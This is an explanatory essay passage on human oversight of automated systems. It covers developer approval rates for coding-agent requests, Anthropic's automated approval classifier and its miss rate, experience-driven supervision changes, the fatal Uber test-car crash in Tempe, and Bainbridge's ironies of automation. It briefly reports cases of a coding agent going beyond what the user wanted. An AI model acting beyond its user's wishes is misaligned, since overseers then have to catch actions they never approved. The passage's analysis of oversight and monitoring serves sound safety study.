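Such a high approval rate doesn't show that the check is worthless, because careful and random rejections can produce the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which would do real damage, and two developers each approve 93% of them. One reads every request and rejects the ten damaging ones, along with 60 others that she merely dislikes. The other rejects 70 requests at random, which on average stops 0.7 of the damaging ones.

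At five seconds a request, each developer spends about 83 minutes on the 1,000 requests. That works out to about eight minutes for each damaging action the careful developer stops, and about two hours for each one the careless developer stops. Eight minutes is well spent if the action would have deleted a week's work. A company can't tell from approval rates which kind of developer it has, but long runs of harmless requests are likely to make careful developers careless.

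Anthropic responded by letting a second program decide many of the requests. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The program is clearly worse than a developer who reads every request carefully, and probably much better than one who approves them all from habit.

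*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, shows how people change their supervision as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. However, the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from being in the loop, where they approved each step, to being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and intervened when needed.

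The reasons developers interrupted the agent are better evidence of the value of human involvement than the approval rate is. In about a third of the cases Anthropic analysed, the developer was supplying missing technical context or a correction. For example, a developer may know that another team is about to replace the file the agent is editing. The theorems require this kind of hidden fact, although the developer could also have included it in the original instructions.

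On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, which often depends on what the developer wants rather than on facts about the code. Only about one in nine stops was to get approval for an action.

These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and used its own models to sort the reasons. The rates of questions and errors may also be different for its newer models. The study didn't include similar tasks that nobody could interrupt, so it can't show how many interruptions improved the work.

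### The test car in Tempe

People usually have some time to notice and undo a coding agent's mistake, but they may have only a few seconds to correct a self-driving car's. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

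In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed what the software did. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one more second before braking in such situations, because false alarms had been making it brake unnecessarily.

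Uber was relying on the operator to act during that second. She had been watching her phone for about a third of the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A person looking at the road would have recognized the shape ahead as a woman walking, which the software did not.

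The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. This fits Elish's description of the human as a crumple zone.

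### Why people watch machines badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people are especially bad at monitoring a machine that almost never fails. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

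She drew on work by Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators during the Second World War. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about a sixth of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that, although the task had not become harder.

Taking over is difficult even for someone who notices the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they don't practise, and that an operator who hasn't been controlling the machine needs time to work out what state it is in. The operator is also left with the failures that the designers couldn't automate a response to, so these tend to be the hardest. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

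A better machine can therefore make the machine and its operator less safe together. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its operator catches 90% of them, which leaves ten. After an improvement, the car makes only 20, but the operator, now used to a car that drives well, catches only 40% of them, which leaves 12. Further improvement would eventually reduce the number of uncaught mistakes, but a company might test its cars on public roads for years before then.

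Waymo avoids this problem by asking its assistants specific questions instead of having them watch the road. This wouldn't have helped in Tempe, because the software detected the danger little more than a second before the impact, and a remote answer takes several seconds. Waymo accepts that its assistants can't help avoid collisions, so the car has to avoid them by itself.

Ordinary drivers who use partial automation still have the operator's job, because the system steers and brakes but they must supervise it. The NTSB (2026) listed the limitations of driver-monitoring systems among the safety problems in its report on crashes involving Ford's partial automation. A camera can check that a driver's eyes are on the road, but it can't check whether she is thinking about what she sees.

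Airports have a partial remedy for the same problem. Their X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, so that screeners have something to find and supervisors can measure how often they find it. Software companies could test developers in the same way by occasionally sending them a harmless request that looks dangerous. The share of these requests that developers reject would show whether they are reading what they approve.
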